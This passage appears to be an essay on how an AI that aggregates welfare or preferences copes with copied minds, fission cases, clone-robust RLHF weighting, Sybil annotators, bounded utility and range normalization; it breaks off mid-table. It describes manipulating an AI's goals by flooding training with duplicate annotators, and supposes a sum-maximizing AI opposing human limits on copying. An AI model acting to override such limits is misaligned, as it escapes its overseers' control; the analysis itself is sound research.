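Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the same person. In his own work on duplicated experience, Bostrom finds it farfetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. This suggests that each copy's suffering counts in full.

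Wei Dai has described a case that supports the opposite view, that extra identical copies add little. You learn that you live in a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running across the universe. The operators are almost out of money. They can shut down 99 copies and keep one running for good, or take a gamble that has a 1% chance of saving all 100 and otherwise loses them all. Both options save one copy on average, so they have the same expected sum of utility. Wei Dai's intuition is to keep the one, because the extra copies add little. But the preference could also come from a fear of losing everything. Someone might likewise save one city for certain rather than take a 1% chance of saving a hundred, without thinking the other 99 are worthless.

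In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether running the same life $N$ times is worth $N$ lives or one. Running one person $N$ times would probably be cheaper than running $N$ different people, because it takes one brain scan instead of $N$ and engineers only have to optimize the software once. If every run counts in full, an AI that maximizes the sum has a reason to fill its computers with copies of one happy life that is cheap to run.

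If duplicates add nothing to the sum, Dr. Evil gains nothing by making identical copies, but he has already given each copy a different memory. A rule that ignores duplicates would have to specify how different a copy must be to count as a new individual. Kent avoids this problem by assuming that the simulations are deterministic and sealed off from the world, so they stay identical. Copies that meet different people would soon diverge.

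### People who are going to split

In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, the philosophers Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan show that a person might gain weight in the sum before any copies exist. They start from the view, defended by David Lewis and others, that if one person will later split into two, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split. This view avoids saying that one person is identical to two different people.

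Suppose six friends are sharing a cherry pie cut into six slices. A first slice gives the eater 32 units of enjoyment and each further slice half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Total enjoyment is highest if each friend gets one slice. Now suppose doctors will split one of the friends into 100 people next week. On Lewis's view, 100 people already share that friend's body, and all of them enjoy whatever it eats. Even the sixth slice, which gives each of them only 1 unit, adds 100 to the total, while any of the other friends would gain only 32 from it. The friend who will split therefore gets the whole pie. Compared with one slice each, this raises the total from 3,360 to 6,300 and the average across all 105 people from 32 to 60.

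By this reasoning, Dr. Evil wouldn't have to make his copies before the AI started, as long as he was going to make them later. But the AI might be able to stop him, which would leave it with one Dr. Evil to count instead of a trillion.

Briggs and Nolan's second case concerns a patient with a week to live. A machine can split the patient in two, but both of the resulting people will spend the week in chronic pain. If the patient's life would have been worth 100 units and the pain reduces that by 5 for each of them, the total rises from 100 to 190, because the patient's decades of past happiness now count in two lives. Maximizing the sum would mean splitting them again and again until the pain almost cancels out the happiness. Each resulting person would be worse off than the patient would have been without the machine.

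An AI could avoid both results by adding up the welfare of person-stages, the momentary parts that make up a life. Only one stage eats the pie, so its enjoyment counts once. But this sum ignores the order of events in a life, which may matter. The philosopher David Velleman argues that a life that rises from a miserable childhood to a contented old age is better than the same life in reverse, though the moments are equally good. The AI could instead treat splitting as ending one person's existence and creating 100 new people. Neither option helps once the 100 have separated, because the AI must then count the welfare of 100 different people.

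### Fixing the date of the count

The AI's designers could fix whose utility counts before anyone can add copies of themselves. A commenter on Wei Dai's story considered counting only people alive in about 2000. Nobody can add copies to a past population, whereas Dr. Evil had a week's notice of the launch. Starting the AI in secret would also stop him, but it would make everyone else suspicious.

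The commenter then asked why 2000 would be fairer than 1900. Ordinary population growth also shifts weight. If two groups had 100 million members each in 1900, and one had quadrupled by 2000 while the other stayed the same size, using the 2000 count instead of the 1900 count raises the larger group's share from 50% to 80%. Dr. Evil's copying has the same effect, but takes a week instead of generations. Another commenter pointed out that some groups increased their share by killing their rivals, and nobody proposes to add the victims back to the count. If we accept population counts despite those killings, it is unclear why we should reject one because of mass uploading.

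One answer is that Dr. Evil makes copies to influence the AI, while parents rarely have children for that purpose. But a rule based on purpose would let the scientist's trillion copies vote, because nobody made them to gain influence. A more useful difference is that children take years to raise and often disagree with their parents, so having them is a slow and unreliable way to gain votes. This is still a difference of degree, so any cutoff will be partly arbitrary.

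A fixed cutoff date is tolerable for deciding who steers the AI, though it leaves out everyone who arrives later. Using one to decide whose welfare counts would be indefensible, because the AI would have to ignore the suffering of anyone born after 2000.

Scott Alexander suggested instead that the AI commit to deleting the copies of anyone who cloned themselves a trillion times, so that nobody who understood the threat would try it. Wei Dai asked which utility function this would increase. If the copies hold 99% of the weight, the sum is higher when the AI keeps them, and Alexander conceded that the idea failed once the copies existed. The AI's announcement that it would ignore Ben's cultivated desire for the garden plot had the same problem.

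### Letting copies share their maker's vote

If humans could duplicate themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Countries could, for example, make people share one vote with their copies. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would then have one vote between them, and he would gain no votes by making more.

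Making copies share one person's weight is the most direct way to remove the incentive to copy, but it should apply only to votes. If a trillion copies also shared one person's weight in the sum of welfare, each copy's agony would count for a trillionth as much as anyone else's, and the AI could torture one to spare an ordinary person an itch. But if each copy's welfare counts in full, running copies can still take resources away from humans.

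Vote-sharing also requires knowing who is a copy of whom. Dr. Evil could design new minds that have his politics but none of his memories, and there would be no original whose vote they had to share. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that existing ways of proving that someone is a distinct human rely on biometrics or social ties. Neither approach transfers to AI agents, and no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

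There would be no need to identify copies if nobody could manipulate the voting rule with extra votes. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that if voters can have any preferences, the only rules under which nobody ever gains by casting several votes, whether identical or different, choose the same outcome no matter how people vote. In a more restricted setting, where the group chooses a set of objects, the rules that resist both duplicate votes and lying include each object either if at least one voter wants it or only if everyone does. Extra votes don't help under these rules because the outcome doesn't depend on how many people want an object. But Dr. Evil could force a proposal through if one vote is enough, or veto it if everyone must agree, without making any copies.

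### Weighing minds by how different they are

Another approach is to give less weight to minds that resemble others. One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed counting hours of unique experience. If a person has lived 300,000 hours, a copy with one hour of its own would count for 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would add up to about 33 million people, although the commenter thought they would still overwhelm humanity. Matching eight billion people would take 2.4 quadrillion copies. The rule makes copying much less effective, but it also gives a 70-year-old ten times the weight of a seven-year-old.

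The same commenter suggested discounting shared goals instead. Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world would count in full, his first copy's for a tenth, the next one's for a hundredth, and so on, so the total could never exceed 10/9 however many copies he made. But if the rule applies to everyone, eight billion people's wish to survive also counts for at most 10/9, barely more than one person's wish to kill them. A rule that discounts similar minds has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives members of a close-knit culture less weight than eccentrics.

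In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) found a mathematical obstacle to sharing weight among near-duplicates. If there is one unusual mind and three that closely resemble each other, it seems fair to give the unusual mind half the weight and let the other three share the rest. If the three are equally different from one another, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets 1/4 and the two get 1/8 each. If all three then become more alike in the same proportions, the third still has twice the weight of each of the others, even when they are almost indistinguishable. Sharing weight exactly among clones therefore conflicts with giving nearly identical minds nearly equal weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer relax the first requirement, so that adding a clone can change the weights of its neighbours but barely affects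 anything far away.

They designed their method for benchmarks, where each task acts as a voter on which AI model is best. They point out that benchmark tasks don't have to be treated equally, as ordinary voters do. Somebody also has to supply the measure of how different the voters are, which would be much more controversial for people than for tasks. Weight-sharing would also allow a new attack. Dr. Evil could copy Alice instead of himself and alter the copies just enough that they support him. Alice would then share her weight with a trillion near-duplicates who vote against her.

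Counting every possible human, instead of only those who exist, would make copying pointless because the count would already include every variant of Dr. Evil. Wei Dai replied that the designers would first have to define which possible minds are human. If they chose a typical mind and included everything similar, their choice of mind would determine the result. If they found the typical mind by averaging existing people, Dr. Evil could pull the average toward himself by making copies.

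A more technical proposal weights each mind by how much information it takes to locate it in the physical world. If each extra bit halves the weight, and picking one copy out of Dr. Evil's archive takes about 40 bits, then each copy gets roughly a trillionth of the weight of a single stored upload, and all the copies together count for about one. The rule handles compression well and works the same way whoever made the copies. But it makes people's weight depend on facts that seem irrelevant to how much they matter. For example, a person's pain would matter less if a program couldn't find that person as easily.

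### Copies that diverge, and limits on making them

Suppose the AI wakes ten of Dr. Evil's copies and gives them separate lives. Thirty years later, one is a gardener and another a judge, and neither wants to rule the world anymore. Each remembers planning the fraud, so they may share some responsibility for it. But it would be strange to give the gardener only an eleventh of a vote when he and the other ten now disagree.

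Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experiences and differ only in how they came to exist. This rules out treating the gardener's interests as less important. A government could count each copy's welfare in full from the start and give the copy a larger share of a vote as it leads a life of its own. But *Deliberative Curation* warns that a waiting period is a weak barrier against patient adversaries, and Dr. Evil could design copies that differ in everything except their loyalty to him.

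Deleting copies also becomes harder to justify the longer they run. Deleting a copy after a minute erases a minute of memories that its original lacks, but deleting the gardener after thirty years would end a life. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace digital minds frequently with newer versions, so many might die young even though they could live for a very long time. That could give them an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives.

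Limiting copying in advance is therefore easier than dealing fairly with the copies afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably set quotas on births or require parents to post a bond covering each child's needs. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

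A bond makes copying more expensive without preventing it. At a dollar per copy, a trillion copies would cost a trillion dollars, which a large state could afford. Quotas restrict reproductive freedom, and enforcing them would mean searching for archives that fit on an ordinary hard drive. An AI that maximizes total welfare would also have a reason to oppose both limits, because preventing good lives lowers the total, so the limits would have to bind the AI even when breaking them would increase total welfare.

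### Clone-robust training for AI

Research on clone-robust aggregation aims to stop near-duplicates from changing an AI's goals, but it mostly addresses duplicated answers, not duplicated voters. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies RLHF, where the annotators correspond to voters and the answers they compare correspond to candidates. Standard RLHF ranks answers by their average win rate, so adding a near-copy of one answer can change which of the others comes first.

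Suppose annotators prefer a romantic description of Paris to an artistic one 60% of the time and to one about food 65% of the time, and prefer art to food 80% of the time. Adding a near-copy of the food description gives art another easy opponent:

| Average win rate | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 62.5% | 60% | 27.5% |
| With a near-copy of the food answer | 63.3% | 66.7% | 35% |

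Art now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar reversal in an experiment where GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and also played the annotators. Under standard training, romance had the highest average reward until they added near-duplicates, after which art did. They propose weighting each answer by the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With these weights, the near-duplicates made little difference. They caution that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

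The 2026 survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats this kind of robustness as a natural first benchmark for reward learning, because generated text contains many near-duplicates. But the method can split weight very unevenly between an answer and its near-copy. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, an answer's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.025 when they add a near-copy, which gets 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the method for this. The uneven split may matter little when two answers say the same thing, but a person in the original answer's position would lose almost their entire vote to a copy.

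None of this stops someone from posing as a thousand annotators, because the method still counts each one's comparisons. The median that Kleine Buening and colleagues use limits the influence of one extreme labeler, but it fails once copies make up more than half the labelers.

Looking for voters who resemble each other wouldn't reliably identify the copies. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies a related problem, in which many AI agents submit reports that may all come from the same evidence. (In a Sybil attack, one participant uses many false identities.) In experiments with a language model, as the number of reports drawn from a single source rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated the reports as independent became overconfident, and the share of its stated ranges that contained the true answer fell from 94% to 26%.

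Bara also tested a tool that groups similar reports to remove duplicates. Changing how the reports presented the evidence shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of independent sources shifted it by only 0.04. Bara concludes that systems need to track where reports come from. A record of who copied whom would help with voters too, but it wouldn't settle how much weight copies should have, because a second Dr. Evil who is awake has a life of his own that can go well or badly, whereas a second report from the same source may add no information.

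## Setting an upper limit on each individual's utility

If no being's utility could pass a fixed limit, a utility monster's gains could not grow until they outweighed everyone else's losses. A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, however good or bad the outcome. One example is

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/100},$$

where $x$ is someone's share of a resource. It starts at 0 and climbs toward 1 without reaching it. A share of 100 units gives 0.632, 500 gives 0.993 and 1,000 gives 0.99995.

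If everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1, no being can gain more than 1 from anything. Two people with 300 units each have a utility of 0.950 apiece, so taking everything from both subtracts 1.90, which is more than any single being could gain. Even 70 units each would protect them, because each would then lose slightly more than 0.5. A single being's gain could still outweigh very small losses spread across many people. If eight billion people each lost a ten-billionth of the range, the total loss would be 0.8, though few people would object to a sacrifice that small.

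The limit also solves the problem in the case of Dan, who wanted to live as long as possible. If $x$ is the number of further years he lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize adds at most a trillionth to the sum. The coin-tossing game that had infinite expected utility for him is now worth about as much as seven more years for certain.

A lower limit on each individual's utility matters as much as an upper one, because without it the AI could still sacrifice everyone else to rescue one being from deep enough misery.

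### Limits of different sizes

All of this assumes that the limit is the same for everyone. Suppose the AI again divides 1,000 units among 100 ordinary people, who have the function above, and one unusual being:

| The being's utility from $x$ units | Its limit | Units for the being | Units for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u(100x)$ | 1 | 4.7 | 9.95 |
| $100\,u(x)$ | 100 | 466 | 5.3 |
| $1{,}000{,}000\,u(x)$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

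The being in the top row needs a hundredth of the resources a person needs to reach the same utility. It gets less than half an ordinary share, because a few units take it nearly to its limit. The being in the bottom row takes everything, because it would have to hold about 1,382 units before the AI gave anyone else their first. With a stock of 10,000 units, it would get 1,467 and each person would get 85, so a finite limit helps people once resources are plentiful enough.

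If each person's utility ranges from zero to one, a being with a limit of a million could outweigh almost a million people who lose their full range, and one with a limit of ten billion could outweigh all of humanity. Both beings' utility would still be bounded, because a bound only has to be finite. A bound therefore doesn't protect anyone unless the monster's limit is also kept close to other people's. Rescaling everyone's utility to a common range would do that, but it is a rule for comparing people and needs its own defence.

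### Axioms that force utility to be bounded

Decision theory offers one argument that a rational agent's utility must have a limit. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that any unbounded utility function allows gambles with infinite expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage published a set of axioms for rational choice in 1954. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen. The economist Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar system in 1971.

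Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present a short argument of this kind. Suppose an agent ranks all gambles consistently, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes, and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. It also accepts two principles. If one gamble turns out at least as well as another no matter what happens, it is at least as good. And if a gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other gamble. Now suppose the agent's utility has no upper limit:

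1. Some game then offers a prize worth at least $2^n$ if a coin first lands heads on toss $n$.
2. If the game stops after $n$ tosses, it is worth at least $n$. The full game never turns out worse than the shortened one, so it is worth at least $n$ too, for every $n$.
3. The full game is therefore better than any of its prizes, since each prize has a finite value.
4. But the game's only possible outcomes are those prizes, so by the second principle the game is better than itself, which is impossible.

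An agent that keeps all these assumptions must have bounded utility. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger's paper contains mathematical errors that invalidate its case against logarithmic utility, but the argument above does not rely on Menger's paper.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020; Jeffrey Sanford Russell, not Stuart Russell) shows how an agent with unbounded utility can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the coin-tossing game, with prizes in dollars. Someone across town offers her a ticket for a separate game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The ride costs $50, which is less than she would gain from the trade, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid only $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer.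 She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid, so she would have been better off staying at home.

### Which axiom to drop

A critic who wants to keep unbounded utility can drop completeness, the requirement that the agent be able to rank every conceivable gamble. Wakker considers this the most questionable of Savage's axioms, and proves that the others allow unbounded utility if the agent only has to rank gambles with finite expected utility. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) had already presented axioms that allow some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without requiring utility to be bounded. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* adds that it is circular to prefer Savage's axioms because they imply a limit, unless there is some other reason to believe in the limit.

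A theorist can drop completeness and leave some gambles unranked, but an AI that faces such a gamble still has to act, so its designers would have to specify what it does. They could hope that such gambles never arise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* points out that expected utility stays finite if large outcomes are unlikely enough, as when each planet is worth 1 and the chance that the universe has exactly $n$ planets is $1/2^n$. The post's author replies that this requires a very strange set of starting beliefs, which give large numbers lower probability just because they are large.

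Another option is to drop continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, which says that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs see little reason for this axiom beyond mathematical convenience. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) drops it and uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. The coin-tossing game then has an expected value of $\log_2 \omega$, where $\omega$ is an infinite number. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing has a billionth of that value, so an AI using these numbers would at least prefer letting Dan play for certain to giving him that chance. Russell and Isaacs object that nothing can be worth exactly as much as the game. A sure outcome with that value would be better than every finite prize, and so better than the game, which only gives finite prizes.

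Hyperreal numbers don't protect anyone from a utility monster. If Dan gets infinite utility from playing, even a tiny chance for him to play outweighs any finite loss to everyone else.

### Attitudes to risk and the quality of a life

Even if we accept every axiom, the theorems limit only a function that describes how an agent ranks gambles. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish this function, which is utility in the decision theorist's sense, from value itself. The value of outcomes might rise without limit while their utility levels off because the agent is cautious.

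Suppose a being's welfare is its number of happy years, $w$, and it ranks gambles by the expected value of $1 - e^{-w/100}$. It prefers 100 years for certain, with a utility of 0.632, to an even chance of a million years or none, with an expected utility of 0.5. This choice shows that the being is averse to risk, not that a million happy years contain less than twice the welfare of a hundred. By assumption, they contain 10,000 times as much. An AI that adds up welfare would count a million-year life as a million units, and the theorems don't rule this out.

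If the AI adds up preferences instead, the theorems apply to the numbers but still don't set a common limit. A bounded function multiplied by a million is still bounded and predicts the same choices, as with Alice's numbers. The axioms are about one agent at a time, so they cannot determine how large that agent's range is compared with anyone else's.

### Finite brains and imagined utopias

A more direct argument for a limit on welfare comes from physics. A finite brain can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. If a being's welfare at a given moment depends only on which of these states its brain is in, its welfare at that moment has a maximum. If the being also lives for a limited time, its lifetime welfare has a maximum too.

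The argument is valid, but the limit it establishes may be very high and need not be the same for everyone. A brain that stores 10 bits has 1,024 possible states, but we can't tell from that number whether the best state is worth 1 or a million units of utility. A larger brain has more states, and a software mind may be able to keep adding hardware and years of life. The argument is more useful for comparing humans, since similar brains probably have similar best states.

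Whether brain size limits welfare also depends on the theory of welfare. If satisfying people's preferences benefits them, and Carol wants the sky to be dark, her life may go better because it is dark, even though the sky is not part of her brain. A being that wanted as many stars as possible could have a small brain and still gain from every new star, so only a limit on the number of stars would cap its gains.

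*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on introspection. When its author imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to bring the world closer to an optimum. By contrast, someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would find that each additional one made the world better by the same amount. A commenter worries that the author's feeling may only reflect people getting used to good things. The introspection may well be accurate for the author, who allows that other people's values could work differently. But an AI would need to know about the minds it will meet, and the paper-clip lover is the kind that could become a utility monster.

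### What a limit costs

Near the limit, even enormous increases in $x$ add almost nothing to a person's utility. If $x$ is measured in years of happy life, another million years adds less than 0.00005 to the utility of someone who already has 1,000. Giving two days of happy life to someone who would otherwise have none adds more to the sum.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this is hard to avoid without accepting something equally strange. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance of getting any of them is below one in $10^{21}$.

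An agent that values each year equally accepts every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it would give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain. The agent with the bounded function accepts three trades and stops at 1,000 years with a probability of 99.7%. It refuses 10,000 years at 99.6%, and would refuse even a trillion years at that probability. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. They prove that every theory is reckless, timid or inconsistent, in the sense that it ranks some A above B and B above C but not A above C.

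Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. But timidity seems the smaller fault in an AI that controls other people's resources, because a timid AI would miss some large gains, while a reckless one would sacrifice everybody for a gamble that would almost certainly fail.

The designers also have to choose the limit and how quickly utility approaches it. Suppose the AI can give another 100 years to someone who has 100, or 20 years to someone who has none. With the function above, the 100 years add 0.23 and the 20 years add 0.18. If the designers replace the 100 in the exponent with 50, the figures become 0.12 and 0.33, so the AI gives the 20 years instead. *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* notes that someone designing a new agent is free to choose a bounded function, but that freedom is not a reason to pick any particular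 number. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a limit low enough to affect real decisions looks like a failure to care about scale, while one far above anything that could happen makes no practical difference.

A limit can also override what people want for themselves. If Dan values each year equally, he prefers a 50% chance of 1,000 years of life to a guaranteed 400. An AI that applies the bounded function to him would choose the 400 years, even though nobody else is affected.

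The limit is most seriously unfair to a being that can gain or suffer more than others. Suppose a digital mind can suffer 1,000 times as much as any human, and the AI gives it the same range as a human. The AI would then let the digital mind suffer its worst agony to spare two people theirs, although its suffering is 500 times as great as theirs combined. If the designers justify the limit as a fact about welfare, they are wrong about this being's welfare. They could instead defend it as a moral rule about how much any one party may count, much as Nojoumian, in *Partial aggregation for prioritarians*, puts an upper bound on the moral significance of benefits. That would be more honest, but the AI would no longer be maximizing summed welfare.

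### Copies, and a limit on the whole sum

Even with a limit on each individual's utility, a group's maximum total utility grows with its size. If each of $n$ copies can have a utility of at most 1, together they can have up to $n$. Dr. Evil's trillion copies, if they were all running, could have a total utility of up to a trillion, compared with eight billion for everyone else.

A limit on each individual's utility gives the AI a reason to make copies of a utility monster. A single being with 1,000 units of resources has a utility of almost exactly 1. If ten copies share those units equally, each has a utility of 0.632 and the total is 6.3. With a hundred copies, the total is 9.5. If copying uses no resources and a copy with nothing has a utility of 0, the total approaches 10 as the number of copies grows, so a monster limited to a utility of 1 could get nearly ten times as much from the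 same resources by dividing itself.

The decision-theoretic argument also applies to the AI's own ranking of gambles. If the AI has to satisfy the axioms, the quantity it maximizes must be bounded, and a sum of bounded utilities isn't if the population can grow without limit. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a theory with a limit on the total, which it calls bounded total utilitarianism:

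$$V = f\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big),$$

where $v_i$ is person $i$'s well-being and $f$ always rises but never passes an upper limit. Forethought, a research organization, finds the idea of such a limit intuitive. Imagine a society of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of a still better future, however good it was.

This limit stops the AI from gambling everything on unlikely, enormous gains for Dan, but it doesn't stop the AI from sacrificing others to a monster whose gains are certain. Since $f$ rises whenever the sum does, it ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the sum. The AI that let 100 people die because 3,162 is a larger total than 3,100 would still let them die.

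A limit on the total also makes the AI's choices depend on lives it can't affect. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy beings to bring the total near the limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose $f$ is $1 - e^{-S/K}$, where $S$ is the total and $K$ is a fixed amount, and $S$ is $20K$ if the histories are true but only $K$ if they are false. If the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million, a small benefit that arrives only if the histories are false still adds about 180 times as much expected value as the same benefit arriving only if they are true. The AI would therefore choose helping one person if the histories are false over helping a hundred people if they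 are true.

An AI that applies a bounded function to total welfare $S$ can even choose an option that is worse for everybody. Suppose one gamble gives Alice and Bob 10 units of welfare each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. In a second gamble, the coin decides which of them gets 9.9 units, and the other gets nothing. Each expects 5 units from the first gamble and 4.95 from the second. But the second guarantees a total of 9.9, so with $f = 1 - e^{-S/10}$ its expected value is 0.63, against 0.43 for the first. In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen raised the general problem that applying a bounded function to total welfare leads to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some. Adding up bounded functions that already describe each person's own attitude to risk avoids this problem, because an option that everyone prefers then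 has the higher expected sum.

A lower limit on the total is even harder to defend. With such a limit, torturing another million people would barely lower the total in a world that already contained vast suffering. Beckstead and Thomas, like Parfit, doubt that suffering matters less as it accumulates.

The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, has proposed a limit based on similarity between lives. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a life adds less value to the world the more similar lives there already are, so the total value of near-duplicates approaches a bound. Because there are only so many kinds of experience, Forethought concludes that the world's total value also has an upper limit, and that no gamble with a tiny probability can have arbitrarily high expected value. This view handles Dr. Evil much better than individual limits do, because his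 nearly identical copies share one low limit instead of having a trillion separate ones. It offers less protection against a single strange being with enormous welfare, because its life resembles no others and would not be discounted.

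## Putting every person's utility on the same scale

A limit on utility protects people from a monster only if the monster's limit is close to their own. Range normalization makes all the limits equal. The AI rescales each person's utility function so that their worst possible outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds up the results. If $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the lowest and highest values of person $i$'s function, the new function is

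$$\hat u_i(o)=\frac{u_i(o)-m_i}{M_i-m_i}.$$

Subtracting $m_i$ moves the worst outcome to 0, and dividing by the range $M_i-m_i$ moves the best to 1. Neither step changes what the person would choose.

Alice's utilities for a film, a walk and an evening at home were 10, 5 and 0. Dividing them by 10 gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Bob's were 0, 6 and 8, and dividing them by 8 gives 0, 0.75 and 1. The walk has the highest total, 1.25, against 1 for each of the others. Doubling Alice's original numbers or tripling Bob's no longer changes the winner, as it did before, because the division cancels any such multiplication.

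### What a claim of 10,000 buys

Suppose Carol's town has to decide about a bus line and a swimming pool as well as the streetlights, and can say yes or no to each. Each of her thousand neighbours has a stake of 5 in the lights, 3 in the bus and 2 in the pool. Their range is 10, the difference between getting their way on everything and on nothing. Carol, who opposes the lights, can claim whatever she likes:

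| Stakes before rescaling | Lights | Bus | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neighbour: 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Carol: 10,000, 6,000, 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Carol: 10,000, 3, 2 | 0.9995 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

If Carol inflates all her numbers, nothing changes. If she claims 10,000 for dark skies alone, her stake rises to almost 1, but her neighbours' stakes add up to 500 and the town gets its lights. Claiming 10 million wouldn't help either. She would also lose nearly all her say over the bus and the pool. Exaggerating one issue could help her only in a close contest, where doubling her weight might tip the result.

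The being that got 100 times as much utility as an ordinary person from any share of resources also loses its advantage. With square-root utility, its rescaled function is the same as everyone else's, so it gets 9.9 of the 1,000 units instead of 990. Sen's pleasure-wizard and disabled person, whose income was split 80 to 20 under a plain sum, now get 50 each.

Range normalization can also rank options differently from a sum in dollars. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* describes a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35 for a product that costs nothing to make, or charge everyone $30. Compared with separate prices, the single price gains adults $18,750 and loses students $7,500, so buyers as a group are better off in dollars. But students would gain much less than adults if the product were free. As a fraction of that maximum gain, the students' benefit falls from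 0.25 to 0.06 under the single price, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the two groups are the same size, the rescaled sum favours charging them different prices.

### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* by weakening the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's ranking of A and B depend only on how each person ranks A against B. This excludes information about how strongly people prefer A, because the evidence for that comes from how they compare A and B with other options. Dhillon and Mertens's main change was to remove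 this restriction.

They assume that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. They then use seven axioms, which Brandl (2020) lists in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*:

- **Individualism:** if nobody cares which option comes about, neither does society.
- **Non-triviality:** society is not indifferent in every case.
- **No ill will:** when only one person cares, society does not simply reverse that person's wishes.
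- **Monotonicity:** suppose society is indifferent between A and B, and someone who didn't care about anything comes to prefer A. Society does not then come to prefer B.
- **Anonymity:** if people swap preferences, society's ranking stays the same.
- **Continuity:** small changes in people's preferences don't make society's ranking jump. (The exact condition is complicated, because a simpler version would be impossible to satisfy.)
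- **Independence of redundant alternatives:** an option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every person. People's views about redundant options don't affect how society ranks the rest.

Dhillon and Mertens prove that the only rule satisfying all seven axioms is to rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and add the results. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights in the sum open, and these axioms make them equal.

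Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof from similar axioms, which makes it easier to see where the equal weights come from:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Put each person's function on the 0-to-1 scale, so that only the weights remain unknown.
2. Assume that the rate at which society trades off Alice's chance of her best outcome against Bob's depends only on their two sets of preferences. Each person's weight then depends only on that person's own preferences.
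3. Assume that changes in people's views about redundant options don't affect this rate. With enough options available, each person's weight must then be the same whatever they prefer.
4. Assume that society treats everyone alike. The weights must then be equal.

Step 2 rules out giving people extra weight because their tastes are unusual, which someone might want to do to protect minorities. Step 3 rules out giving people less weight because they have bad taste. Börgers and Choo argue only that a planner whose choices satisfy these axioms must be adding up utilities on a 0-to-1 scale. They don't argue that society ought to satisfy the axioms.

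Other statistics can fix the scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that giving every person's utility function the same variance is the best way to give everyone an equal say.

### A cookie and an odd number of stars

People in early online discussions of Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests, found cases where range normalization gives disturbing results. In one of them, Alice is fixated on a cookie. The worst outcome for both her and Bob is that everybody is tortured, which scores 0, and the best is getting everything they want, which scores 1:

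| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
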